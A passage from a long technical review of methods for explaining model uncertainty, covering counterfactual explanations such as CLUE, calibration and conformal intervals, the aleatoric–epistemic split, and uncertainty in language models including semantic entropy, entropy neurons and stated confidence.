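Doctors have tried a related method for single networks. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* measures uncertainty by how badly a model reconstructs its inputs. The full method, egRUE, multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by its share of the attribution for the prediction, so a feature counts only if the network uses it and reconstructs it badly.

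In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The prediction had an uncertainty score of 0.92, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. That is sensible, but the score shows only that the network reconstructed the yes-or-no answer badly, not that a more detailed answer would help. Reconstruction error also largely misses aleatoric uncertainty. If a common type of patient has an even chance of two outcomes, the network can reconstruct the record well and give it a low uncertainty score.

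The evidence for the explanations is still thin. The study compared them only with other versions based on reconstruction error, and the differences could be small. On images of blood cells, for example, egRUE scored 0.148 in a test that removes features, compared with 0.144 for a version using Integrated Gradients. Five medical experts answered nine questions about such images, seeing the uncertainty score first and the explanation afterwards. With the score alone, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations generally lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty scores. For wrong predictions with low scores, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four responses. In all four, the experts said the explanation matched their own doubts about the image.

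## What would make the model more certain

The attributions in the previous section link a model's uncertainty to parts of its input, but they don't show how to reduce it. The 95-year-old patient's age, for example, lies outside the training data. The model would be more certain if the patient were 65, if the hospital had records of people in their nineties, or if the developers had assumed that risk changes more slowly with age. These are changes to the input, the data and the modelling assumptions, and an explanation method usually identifies only one of the three.

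### A different input

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. Simply following the gradient of the uncertainty, adjusting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it, fails to produce a realistic change. Antorán and colleagues show that one such step on a handwritten digit gives a low-entropy image, but only by scattering noise over the original, including in places where no digit has any ink. The network is confident about such an image only because training never constrained its output on images like it.

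CLUE avoids these images by searching through the short codes of an autoencoder. A decoder turns each code z into a realistic input g(z). For digits, the code has 20 numbers, compared with 784 pixels. CLUE looks for the code that minimises

L(z) = H(g(z)) + λ |g(z) − x₀|

The first term of L is the model's uncertainty about the decoded input. The second is the total absolute difference from the original input x₀, multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 0.1, a change of total size 2 that lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.30 scores 0.50, which is better than the 0.69 for leaving the input alone. An optional extra term discourages changes to the predicted label. The search starts at the original input's code and takes at most 35 gradient steps to reduce L. The explanation is the difference between the result and the original, so it can show that a digit is missing a stroke, while an ordinary attribution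 can only score what is already in the input.

Starting from slightly different codes can give different answers. In one example, a model that predicts reoffending was uncertain about a woman over 45 who faced a felony charge and had one prior conviction. It would have been more certain if she had faced a misdemeanour charge with no prior convictions, or if she had been a man aged 25 to 45.

The explanation also depends on the autoencoder. A small one can't reproduce unusual features, so merely encoding and decoding an uncertain digit makes the network more certain about it. CLUE then highlights what the autoencoder failed to reproduce, which may have nothing to do with the network's uncertainty. Larger autoencoders reduce this problem.

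### A test with a known data generator

Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a real case, so Antorán and colleagues built datasets for which they could calculate it. They trained a generative model on each of five real datasets and treated its distribution as the true one. They then drew artificial cases from it, trained a Bayesian neural network and CLUE's autoencoder on those cases, and generated counterfactuals for the uncertain ones. For each counterfactual, they used the generative model to calculate the outcome's true uncertainty before and after the change. For epistemic uncertainty, they measured how much the network's error fell. A change that lowered only the network's own uncertainty estimate would improve neither measure.

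The comparison included a single gradient step and U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with values that are likely given the others. Each score in the table combines the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Dataset (number of features) | Gradient step, epistemic / aleatoric | CLUE, epistemic / aleatoric | U-FIDO, epistemic / aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
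| Law students' grades (4) | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
| Reoffending (7) | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.02 |
| Credit default (23) | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits (784) | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.50 |

CLUE and U-FIDO each had the best score in four of the ten comparisons, and CLUE's clearest advantage was on images. CLUE did better in a second set of ten comparisons, which scored how plausible the changed input was instead of how small the change was. The paper's table shows that CLUE won six of these and tied one, although the text says it won eight.

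### The user study

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. They split 40 graduate students in machine learning into four groups of ten. Each student answered 18 questions about the law school and reoffending datasets. For each question, students saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a new case. The groups differed only in where the certain case came from.

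| Source of the certain example | All questions | New case was certain | New case was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from the new cases the model was certain about. The researchers had asked another participant to pair each new case with a similar uncertain example, so most students answered "uncertain" unless the certain example gave them a reason not to. Judging by the percentages, the model was certain about ten of the 18 new cases, so a student who always answered "certain" would have scored 56%, more than the gradient group.

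The difference of 20 percentage points is large, but the study overstates the strength of its evidence. It reports p-values as low as 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, which no rank test can produce if each of the 20 people in a comparison counts as one observation. The researchers acknowledge that their observations may not be independent. The study also measured how well students could predict the model's uncertainty, not whether they would make better decisions about applicants or defendants.

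In a smaller study, the researchers created a known gap in the training images by deleting sevens with a crossbar and fours with a closed top. They then trained a network on the remaining fours, sevens and nines. Five students who saw only labelled examples predicted the network's uncertainty correctly 67% of the time, compared with 88% for five others who also saw CLUE's suggestions.

### More varied and faster counterfactuals

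*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) addresses two weaknesses of CLUE, which is slow and returns only one explanation at a time. The first variant, δ-CLUE, starts the search from many random codes and keeps every result within a distance δ of the original's code. Many of these results are nearly the same, so a second variant, ∇-CLUE, searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and rewards variety. For an ambiguous digit, the set might include both a clear 7 and a clear 9. Increasing the variety made the model only slightly less certain about the counterfactuals on average.

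The third variant, GLAM-CLUE, learns a single shift for a whole group, such as all uncertain fours, that moves their codes towards those of clear fours. After about 18 seconds of training, it took 0.024 seconds per image, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. The network classified 98% of its results as fours, compared with 87% for CLUE, which doesn't aim for a particular class. But every uncertain four gets the same shift, so the explanation describes the group better than the individual image. Ley and colleagues did not test any of the variants on users.

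Other recent methods use uncertainty for a different purpose. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) generates counterfactuals that remain valid for many plausible models, so that retraining is less likely to invalidate the advice. However, it aims to change the prediction rather than make the model more certain. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses uncertainty to define what makes a counterfactual good.

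### Certainty about someone else

CLUE finds a similar input about which the model is certain. This is useful when the original input can be changed, as when a radiographer retakes a blurred scan or a clerk corrects a mistyped age. In most other cases, it does not help with the original input. A judge learns nothing more about the woman in the example from knowing that the model would be certain about a man aged 25 to 45.

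A counterfactual explanation may suggest changing a feature that did not cause the uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a patient even odds of recovery because a symptom can indicate either of two diseases. Dangerously high blood pressure would make a bad outcome almost certain, so the counterfactual might raise the patient's blood pressure, even though this would not settle which disease the patient has.

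A doctor could instead collect more information about the same patient. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) treats uncertainty about a person as missing data, such as the answers a student has not yet given. Each new answer reduces uncertainty about what the student knows, and an unlimited number would remove it, leaving only random variation such as careless mistakes. Unlike CLUE, this approach adds to the person's record instead of replacing it.

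### More data or different data

Collecting more records like those a hospital already has may not help the 95-year-old patient. Young (2026) proves this with a construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In medical terms, suppose a drug either cures everyone over 70 or cures none of them, with equal probability, and its effect on younger people is unrelated to its effect on older people. A million records of younger patients would leave the uncertainty about whether the drug cures a patient over 70 at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, and a single record of a patient over 70 would remove it.

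Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would. The two parts differ only in degree when the training data contains a few relevant cases. If one record in 1,000 comes from an older patient, the hospital needs about 700 records to halve the expected uncertainty in the drug example.

More of the same data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's experiments with Gaussian processes, the uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training points grew from 2 to 32. A system that reports only "high epistemic uncertainty" could therefore lead a hospital to pay for records that don't help. A useful explanation would also identify which records are missing, as the eyeglasses experiment in the previous section did for photos.

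### Uncertainty from calibration data

Calibration data can also be a source of uncertainty. The software package *Calibrated Explanations* shows this uncertainty with a method called Venn-Abers. Suppose that ten calibration cases had roughly the same model score as a new patient, and seven of them had the disease. The method adds the new patient to the group, first as healthy and then as ill, which gives a probability interval from 7/11 to 8/11, or 0.64 to 0.73. With 1,000 such cases, 700 of them ill, the interval would run only from 0.699 to 0.700. The full method also ensures that the probability never falls as the score rises. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) uses the width of this interval to show how certain the probability is.

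According to *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), the package gives the calibrated prediction with its interval, then a list of rules such as "age over 70", each with a weight and its own interval. For numeric outcomes, it can also explain the probability that the outcome will fall below a chosen threshold, for example that a hospital stay will last less than five days.

A wide interval suggests that more calibration cases with similar scores would help, but patients with similar scores may have little else in common. If the 95-year-old gets the same score as 1,000 younger patients, the interval will be narrow, even though none of those patients shows how the model performs for people in their nineties.

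*ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) traces the width of a conformal interval to groups of calibration cases. The interval is μ ± qσ, where μ is the prediction, σ measures how unstable the model is for this input, and q depends on the errors in the calibration data. The method groups the calibration cases by their features, predictions and instability. It then gives almost no weight to the group least like the new case and recalculates q. It keeps the change if the interval doesn't widen, then continues with the next group. The total reduction in width counts as "reducible" uncertainty.

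In one example, a model predicted the price of a seven-year-old car listed at about $40,300. The interval around its prediction narrowed by 6.4%, from $4,855 to $4,545. Yapicioglu and colleagues trace this mainly to the model's errors on very old cars with high mileage, which had made the interval too wide for a newer car. A pricing team could calibrate expensive cars separately.

The 6.4% reduction means little because it depends on the number of groups. It was 2.7% with two groups, 23.2% with six, and 18.8% with eight. The method also never accepts a wider interval. If the most similar cars were harder to price than average, the correct interval would be wider, but the method would report only that there was nothing to reduce. Choosing the narrowest interval predictably lowers coverage. On four other datasets, the final intervals included the true answer 85% to 87% of the time, below the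 90% target. Yapicioglu and colleagues claim no guarantee for these intervals and present them only as a diagnostic tool.

They also report that the reduction in width correlated strongly with the model's instability, usually above 0.9. Most of that correlation arises because the width is 2qσ, so any reduction in q is multiplied by σ. The percentage reduction doesn't contain σ, and its correlation with instability ranged from −0.60 to 0.90. There is therefore little evidence that the method identifies what the model has failed to learn. It changes which past errors count towards the interval, but not the prediction or the training data.

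### Different modelling assumptions

The same data can also leave a model more or less certain depending on its prior. Suppose three of four patients recover after a new treatment. A convenient prior for the recovery rate is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). After s recoveries and f failures, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f). Under Beta(1, 1), every recovery rate is equally plausible, while Beta(10, 10) puts more weight on rates near one half.

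| Prior | Posterior | Mean recovery rate | Standard deviation of the rate | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Beta(10, 10) | Beta(13, 11) | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The stronger prior makes the model more certain about the recovery rate. It also pulls the estimated rate towards one half, which makes the model less certain about whether the next patient will recover. With 300 recoveries among 400 patients, the mean would be 0.75 under the weaker prior and 0.74 under the stronger one, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

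Someone who started from Beta(1, 1) and observed 18 earlier patients, nine of whom recovered, would also get Beta(10, 10). The extra certainty about the rate is justified if those patients exist, but not if the modeller chose the prior for convenience, although the calculation is the same.

Assumptions matter most where there is no data. Suppose a Gaussian process has learned the exact risk at age 70 and must predict the risk at 95. With a common covariance function, the correlation between the risks at the two ages is exp(−25²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. The fraction of the prior variance that remains at 95 is 1 minus the square of that correlation, which is 99.8% for a length scale of 10 years but only 22% for 50 years. Records of younger patients can help to estimate the length scale, but they can't show that it still applies after 70.

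The lack of patients over 70 in the data only partly explains the model's uncertainty. The rest comes from the length scale assumed in the prior. Feature attributions are normally computed with the prior held fixed, so they can't show its effect. A developer can measure that effect by refitting the model with other reasonable priors and reporting how much the uncertainty changes.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

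Advice about how to reduce uncertainty usually relies on splitting it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. A doctor who hears that the uncertainty is aleatoric will assume that more data can't help. Critics argue that the usual entropy formula doesn't support this conclusion.

Some of their objections concern the formula itself. Wimmer and colleagues showed that it can give odd results, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several, including that epistemic uncertainty isn't highest under complete ignorance. If every probability of a disease is equally plausible, the epistemic part is 0.19 nats, compared with 0.69 for the earlier ensemble whose two members contradict each other. *An Isotropic Approach* recommends splitting the variance of each label instead and says that this avoids the violations, but this one remains, since the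 epistemic variance is 0.08 under complete ignorance and 0.25 for the ensemble.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. The aleatoric term, for example, only estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and the estimate can be badly wrong, but people read it as that entropy itself. In the first row of the beta table, the aleatoric part is 0.56. If the true recovery rate is one half, unlimited data would leave 0.69, which is more than the current total of 0.64. More data would then correctly make the model less certain about the next patient. The paper proposes starting from the decision and its loss, then asking how far new data would be expected to reduce that loss.

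A more basic problem is that, in Young's drug example, the uncertainty counts as epistemic under the formula even though more of the same data never reduces it. The formula and the definition of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible with more training data" therefore can't both be right. Young accepts that the definition could consistently require only that some data reduce the uncertainty, but points out that anyone explaining the uncertainty would then have to say which data.

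The estimates also have practical problems. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from such formulas were so closely correlated that they hardly measured different things. Some of this correlation is in the data, and no formula could remove it. Young adds that ensemble disagreement can depend on training rather than on missing knowledge. In one simulation, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats while disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, because the networks had all learned the same cautious answer. In a linear model with more weights than training cases, by contrast, doubling the spread of the random starting weights quadruples the ensemble's variance.

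Researchers who defend the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mostly compare each part with something outside the model. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a model that recognises facial expressions. It compares aleatoric uncertainty with disagreement among human annotators, and epistemic uncertainty with a change in the type of images, but notes that both increase when images are corrupted. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that epistemic uncertainty tracked the model's errors, while aleatoric uncertainty tracked human disagreement, but only on datasets that record such disagreement. This suggests that a model can learn to separate the two if its training data separates them.

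*Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) tests the definition directly. It trains ensembles on resampled versions of a simulated network of connected items. As the network grew from 500 to 10,000 items, epistemic uncertainty fell by 61% to 94%, depending on the type of model, while aleatoric uncertainty levelled off. This is how the two should behave, although epistemic uncertainty did not fall steadily for one type of model on a second simulated network. But all the new data came from the same source as the old, so the test could not reveal the kind of uncertainty in Young's drug example.

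These replies show that the split can be informative in a particular setting, but not that a given amount of uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic in itself. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues, from a statistical perspective, that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

### When noise becomes reducible

Adding a feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of patients with the same symptoms, 500 of whom recovered. The model gives the next patient even odds, and almost all the uncertainty is aleatoric. A laboratory then discovers a gene variant that half of these patients carry. In truth, 90% of carriers recover, compared with 10% of the others, but the laboratory has tested only ten carriers so far, nine of whom recovered. With a Beta(1, 1) prior,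 the model's uncertainty about a new carrier is as follows:

| Model | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the variant | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| With the variant, ten carriers tested | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| With the variant, very many carriers tested | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The variant eventually removes more than half of the uncertainty that the first model treated as irreducible. In the meantime, epistemic uncertainty rises, because splitting the patients by genotype leaves fewer similar cases. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the same effect with two overlapping classes. A second feature separates them but also creates regions with no data.

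An explanation based on the first model would describe the uncertainty as noise, which could lead the doctor to conclude that further tests are pointless, even though a genetic test would help this patient. An explanation based on the second model would describe part of the uncertainty as epistemic and recommend testing more carriers. Both are correct about their own model, so an explanation that calls uncertainty "noise" or "epistemic" should also state which features and which source of data it assumes. Feature attribution can't supply this information, because it divides the first model's 0.69 nats only among the recorded features and can't assign any to a variant that nobody has measured.

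## Explaining uncertainty in language models

A language model doesn't choose from a fixed list of outcomes such as "ill" and "healthy". It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

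*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the score of a single token, the probability of the whole text and the correctness of the answer as possible targets for an explanation. The features can be tokens, sentences or entire documents. The entropy of the next token is the easiest target to compute, but it can be high when nothing important is in doubt. After "The clinic opens", a model might give similar probabilities to "at" and "every" even if it gives one opening time a very high probability.

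### Wording and meaning

Suppose someone asks when a clinic opens, and a model has four equally likely answers: "9 a.m.", "At nine in the morning", "It opens at 9 a.m." and "10 a.m." The entropy over these phrasings is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The first three mean the same thing, so there are only two meanings, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56 nats. The other 0.82 nats are uncertainty about wording, which doesn't matter to the person asking.

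Averages over tokens can also hide uncertainty about meaning. For example, a long reply might contain 50 nearly certain tokens and one very uncertain token that gives an opening hour. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out that a model may assign high probability to each token and still be uncertain about the meaning of its answer.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to measure only the uncertainty about meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation in three steps: sample several answers to the same prompt, group the answers that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. One direction isn't enough, because "It opens at 9 a.m." implies "It opens in the morning" but isn't implied by it. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a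 second, smaller model checks both directions and must give each a probability above 0.5. Each group's share of the samples serves as its probability. With five samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers mean the same, to ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, when they all differ in meaning.

Small samples can miss an alternative answer. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, five samples will miss it in 59% of cases. Semantic entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* suggests that the probabilities of the answer's tokens might catch some of these cases. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) use logits instead, because turning logits into probabilities discards their overall size.

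In practice, separating meaning from wording may not help much in detecting errors. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models with 24 to 31 billion weights on four question-answering benchmarks, and measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one of similar length. The rate was 66.0% for semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers, and 65.9% for the average token entropy of a single reasoning text. However, these benchmarks mostly have short answers with few possible phrasings, so semantic entropy might have a larger advantage on open-ended questions.

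Neither measure identifies the cause of the uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes three causes: ambiguity in the prompt, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in how the software picks tokens. Its method separates them by rephrasing the prompt, comparing slightly retrained copies of the model, and changing the sampling procedure. But a model may also change its answer between phrasings because its knowledge is shaky. In the paper's example, the question of which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a given date in 1993 scores 0.72 for input ambiguity, although it isn't obviously ambiguous.

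### Ambiguous phrases in the prompt

A user can fix an ambiguous prompt if they know which phrase to clarify. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides the uncertainty among ambiguous phrases. In the paper's example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the user asks whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river.

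ShaQ uses one language model to find the ambiguous phrases in a question and another to write possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question several times under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The value of a set of phrases is the average drop in entropy from clarifying them, and each phrase's attribution is its Shapley value.

If all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, "yes" has a probability of 0.25.

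| Clarified phrases | Average entropy left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.56 | 0 |
| the man only | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| the bank only | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| both | 0 | 0.56 |

Each phrase adds 0.22 if the user clarifies it first and 0.35 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.28. A single clarification can still raise the entropy, as the negative test result did earlier. In this example, the entropy rises to 0.69 nats if the man turns out to be a customer.

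The calculation also treats the clarifications as independent. Lee and colleagues note that a bank robber is unlikely to be at a riverbank, yet their method gives that combination as much weight as the others. The same problem arises when software fills in missing features independently and produces impossible patients.

ShaQ was good at distinguishing ambiguous from unambiguous inputs. On a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, its AUC with GPT-5.4 mini was 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Results were closer on a question-answering benchmark, where an earlier clarification method did slightly better with one choice of models (0.65 against 0.64). These tests used the sum of ShaQ's attributions, which equals the total that the earlier method also estimates. Any advantage must therefore come from how ShaQ writes clarifications and groups answers, not from how it divides that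 total into attributions.

A second test did use the separate attributions. A language model played the user and revised ambiguous questions after seeing either ShaQ's score for each phrase or only the semantic entropy of the whole question. Entropy fell by about 10% with ShaQ's scores, compared with about 9% without them, and the revisions changed an average of 5.5 words instead of 6.5. The benefit is small, and people might respond differently.

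ShaQ can't explain uncertainty when a question is clear but its subject is obscure, because the question has no phrase to clarify. Lee and colleagues call uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric, although the user could remove it by adding one more sentence.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) measures how uncertain each prompt token would be if it were hidden, rather than how uncertain the model is about its response. It calculates each hidden token's entropy from the rest of the prompt, then again with the model's response included. If a prompt asks for the capital of France and the response is "Paris", the response makes the hidden word "France" much easier to guess. This shows which words are closely tied to the response, but a word can be closely tied to it even when the model is certain about that response.

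### Written reasons for doubt

Fact-checkers often have to weigh sources that contradict each other, and a score such as "73% confident" doesn't show which parts of the evidence to check. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren et al., 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that explains a model's uncertainty in words. This CLUE is unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name.

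The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and gives probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". The method explains the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of these probabilities. It first selects the last-layer attention head that matters most for the verdict. An attention head is a component that determines how much each token draws on other tokens. The method then finds pairs of phrases that this head links strongly, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three most strongly linked pairs go into a prompt that asks the original model to explain how they affect its confidence. A second version also steers the model towards these phrases by reducing 100 heads' attention to all other text.

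To check whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. They measured how much each insertion changed the entropy and noted whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. The table shows the correlation between the two for three models.

| Method | Health claims | General claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt asking for reasons | −0.11 to −0.03 | −0.13 to −0.08 |
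| Prompt with the selected phrases | about 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Selected phrases and steering | 0.02 to 0.03 | about 0.10 |

When asked for reasons with an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned influential words slightly less often than other words. The new method reversed this, but its correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. The test also ignores the direction of an influence, so an explanation could pass by naming a conflict that made the model more certain.

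The method can produce such errors because it selects phrases for their importance to the verdict rather than to the entropy, and a different model decides whether they conflict. The resulting text may accurately describe a contradiction between two sources even if that contradiction had little effect on the model's uncertainty.

The human evaluation gives only weak support for the new method. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each claim, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of the method's two versions. One of the new method's two explanations ranked first for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would give 67%. The figure for helpfulness was only slightly higher, at 73%. Sun and colleagues tested models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, and only on uncertainty from conflicting evidence, not from missing evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge.

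In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues use a second language model to compare several answers from the first. Based on how the answers disagree, the second model judges whether the question is ambiguous, the first model lacks knowledge, or both, and it names the missing facts. This could help a user decide what to add to the prompt. But the second model has access only to the answers, so it can only infer why the first model is uncertain.

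### Neurons that lower confidence

Other researchers look for the components in a model that control its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons", which make a model less confident while hardly changing which token it ranks first.

Entropy neurons change the logits indirectly. Each layer adds to a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final matrix turns this state into logits. Some directions of the hidden state barely affect the logits, and entropy neurons write mostly in those directions. This increases the state's magnitude without directly changing the logits. A normalisation step then scales the state back to a standard magnitude, which shrinks the part that does determine the logits. If logits of 4, 2 and 0 shrink to 2, 1 and 0, the top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy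 rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, but the tokens' ranking stays the same.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this on passages that repeat themselves, where GPT-2 Small can predict the second half confidently. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy fell by up to 70%, consistent with the proposed mechanism. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the model's loss when the model was right but limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

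The evidence for entropy neurons is good, but it comes from old, small models. Stolfo and colleagues found them in models with up to 7 billion weights, and the neurons' effects varied between models. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) found that these neurons also suppress copying from the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Disabling them changed the generated text significantly, so their role may go beyond adjusting confidence. Entropy neurons also show how a model lowers its confidence but not why, and they act on the next-token prediction, which mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning.

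### Recognising a name

A language model can be uncertain because it has learned nothing about the person or thing in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break the hidden state into many directions, only a few of them active at once. They found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name. The paper reports that strengthening these directions can make the model refuse questions about people it recognises, or invent facts about people it doesn't.

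Anthropic researchers found a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declines to answer by default, but patterns for familiar names suppress that default. This can cause errors when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and invented a paper by that person.

The circuit therefore responds to familiarity, not to whether the model knows the answer. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, also reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked about it in Arabic, and that interventions on the model's recognition mechanism still worked. An explanation such as "the model was confident because it recognised the name" could be accurate even when the answer is wrong. Gemma 2 2B is small and Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old, so neither result shows that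 the strongest current models work the same way.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Users of a commercial model usually can't see its hidden state, so they may ask it how confident it is, but the answer is often uninformative. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) attributes confident falsehoods to a gap between a model's semantic entropy and the uncertainty it expresses.

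A language model may compute its confidence before stating it, rather than making it up on request. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, which gave an answer and then rated its confidence. They took the hidden state at the line break after an uncertain answer and inserted it at the same place after a confident one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between equally confident answers had much less effect, and swaps at the next token didn't produce this directional effect.

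Kumaran and colleagues blocked information within the model to find out how it rates its own answer. When they prevented the final step from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating changed no more than in a control test. Blocking the line break after the answer instead changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in the control. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has written it, and to retrieve that assessment later. The moderate effects suggest that information also reaches the rating by other routes.

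The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the token probabilities, so this assessment isn't just a summary of those probabilities. But stated confidence was no better at detecting errors, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights.

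In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make stated confidence too high in two models with 3 billion weights. They compared each model's scores for high ratings, such as 90, with its scores for low ones, such as 10. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 internal connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the difference.

They then reduced the influence of the ten most important components, either by steering them or by replacing their activity with a fixed average. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the stated confidence. Lower values are better for both.

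| Intervention | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Moderate steering | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Fixed average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Both interventions lowered confidence as predicted. But a model that is right 20% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 20%, which would not help users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The fixed average may have had a similar problem, since its calibration error was lower than that of moderate steering but its squared error was higher. Zhao and colleagues also stress that they measured stated confidence, not epistemic uncertainty. Their interventions changed the model's reported confidence, but this doesn't show that they changed its knowledge or the uncertainty of its answers.

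### Reading different kinds of doubt

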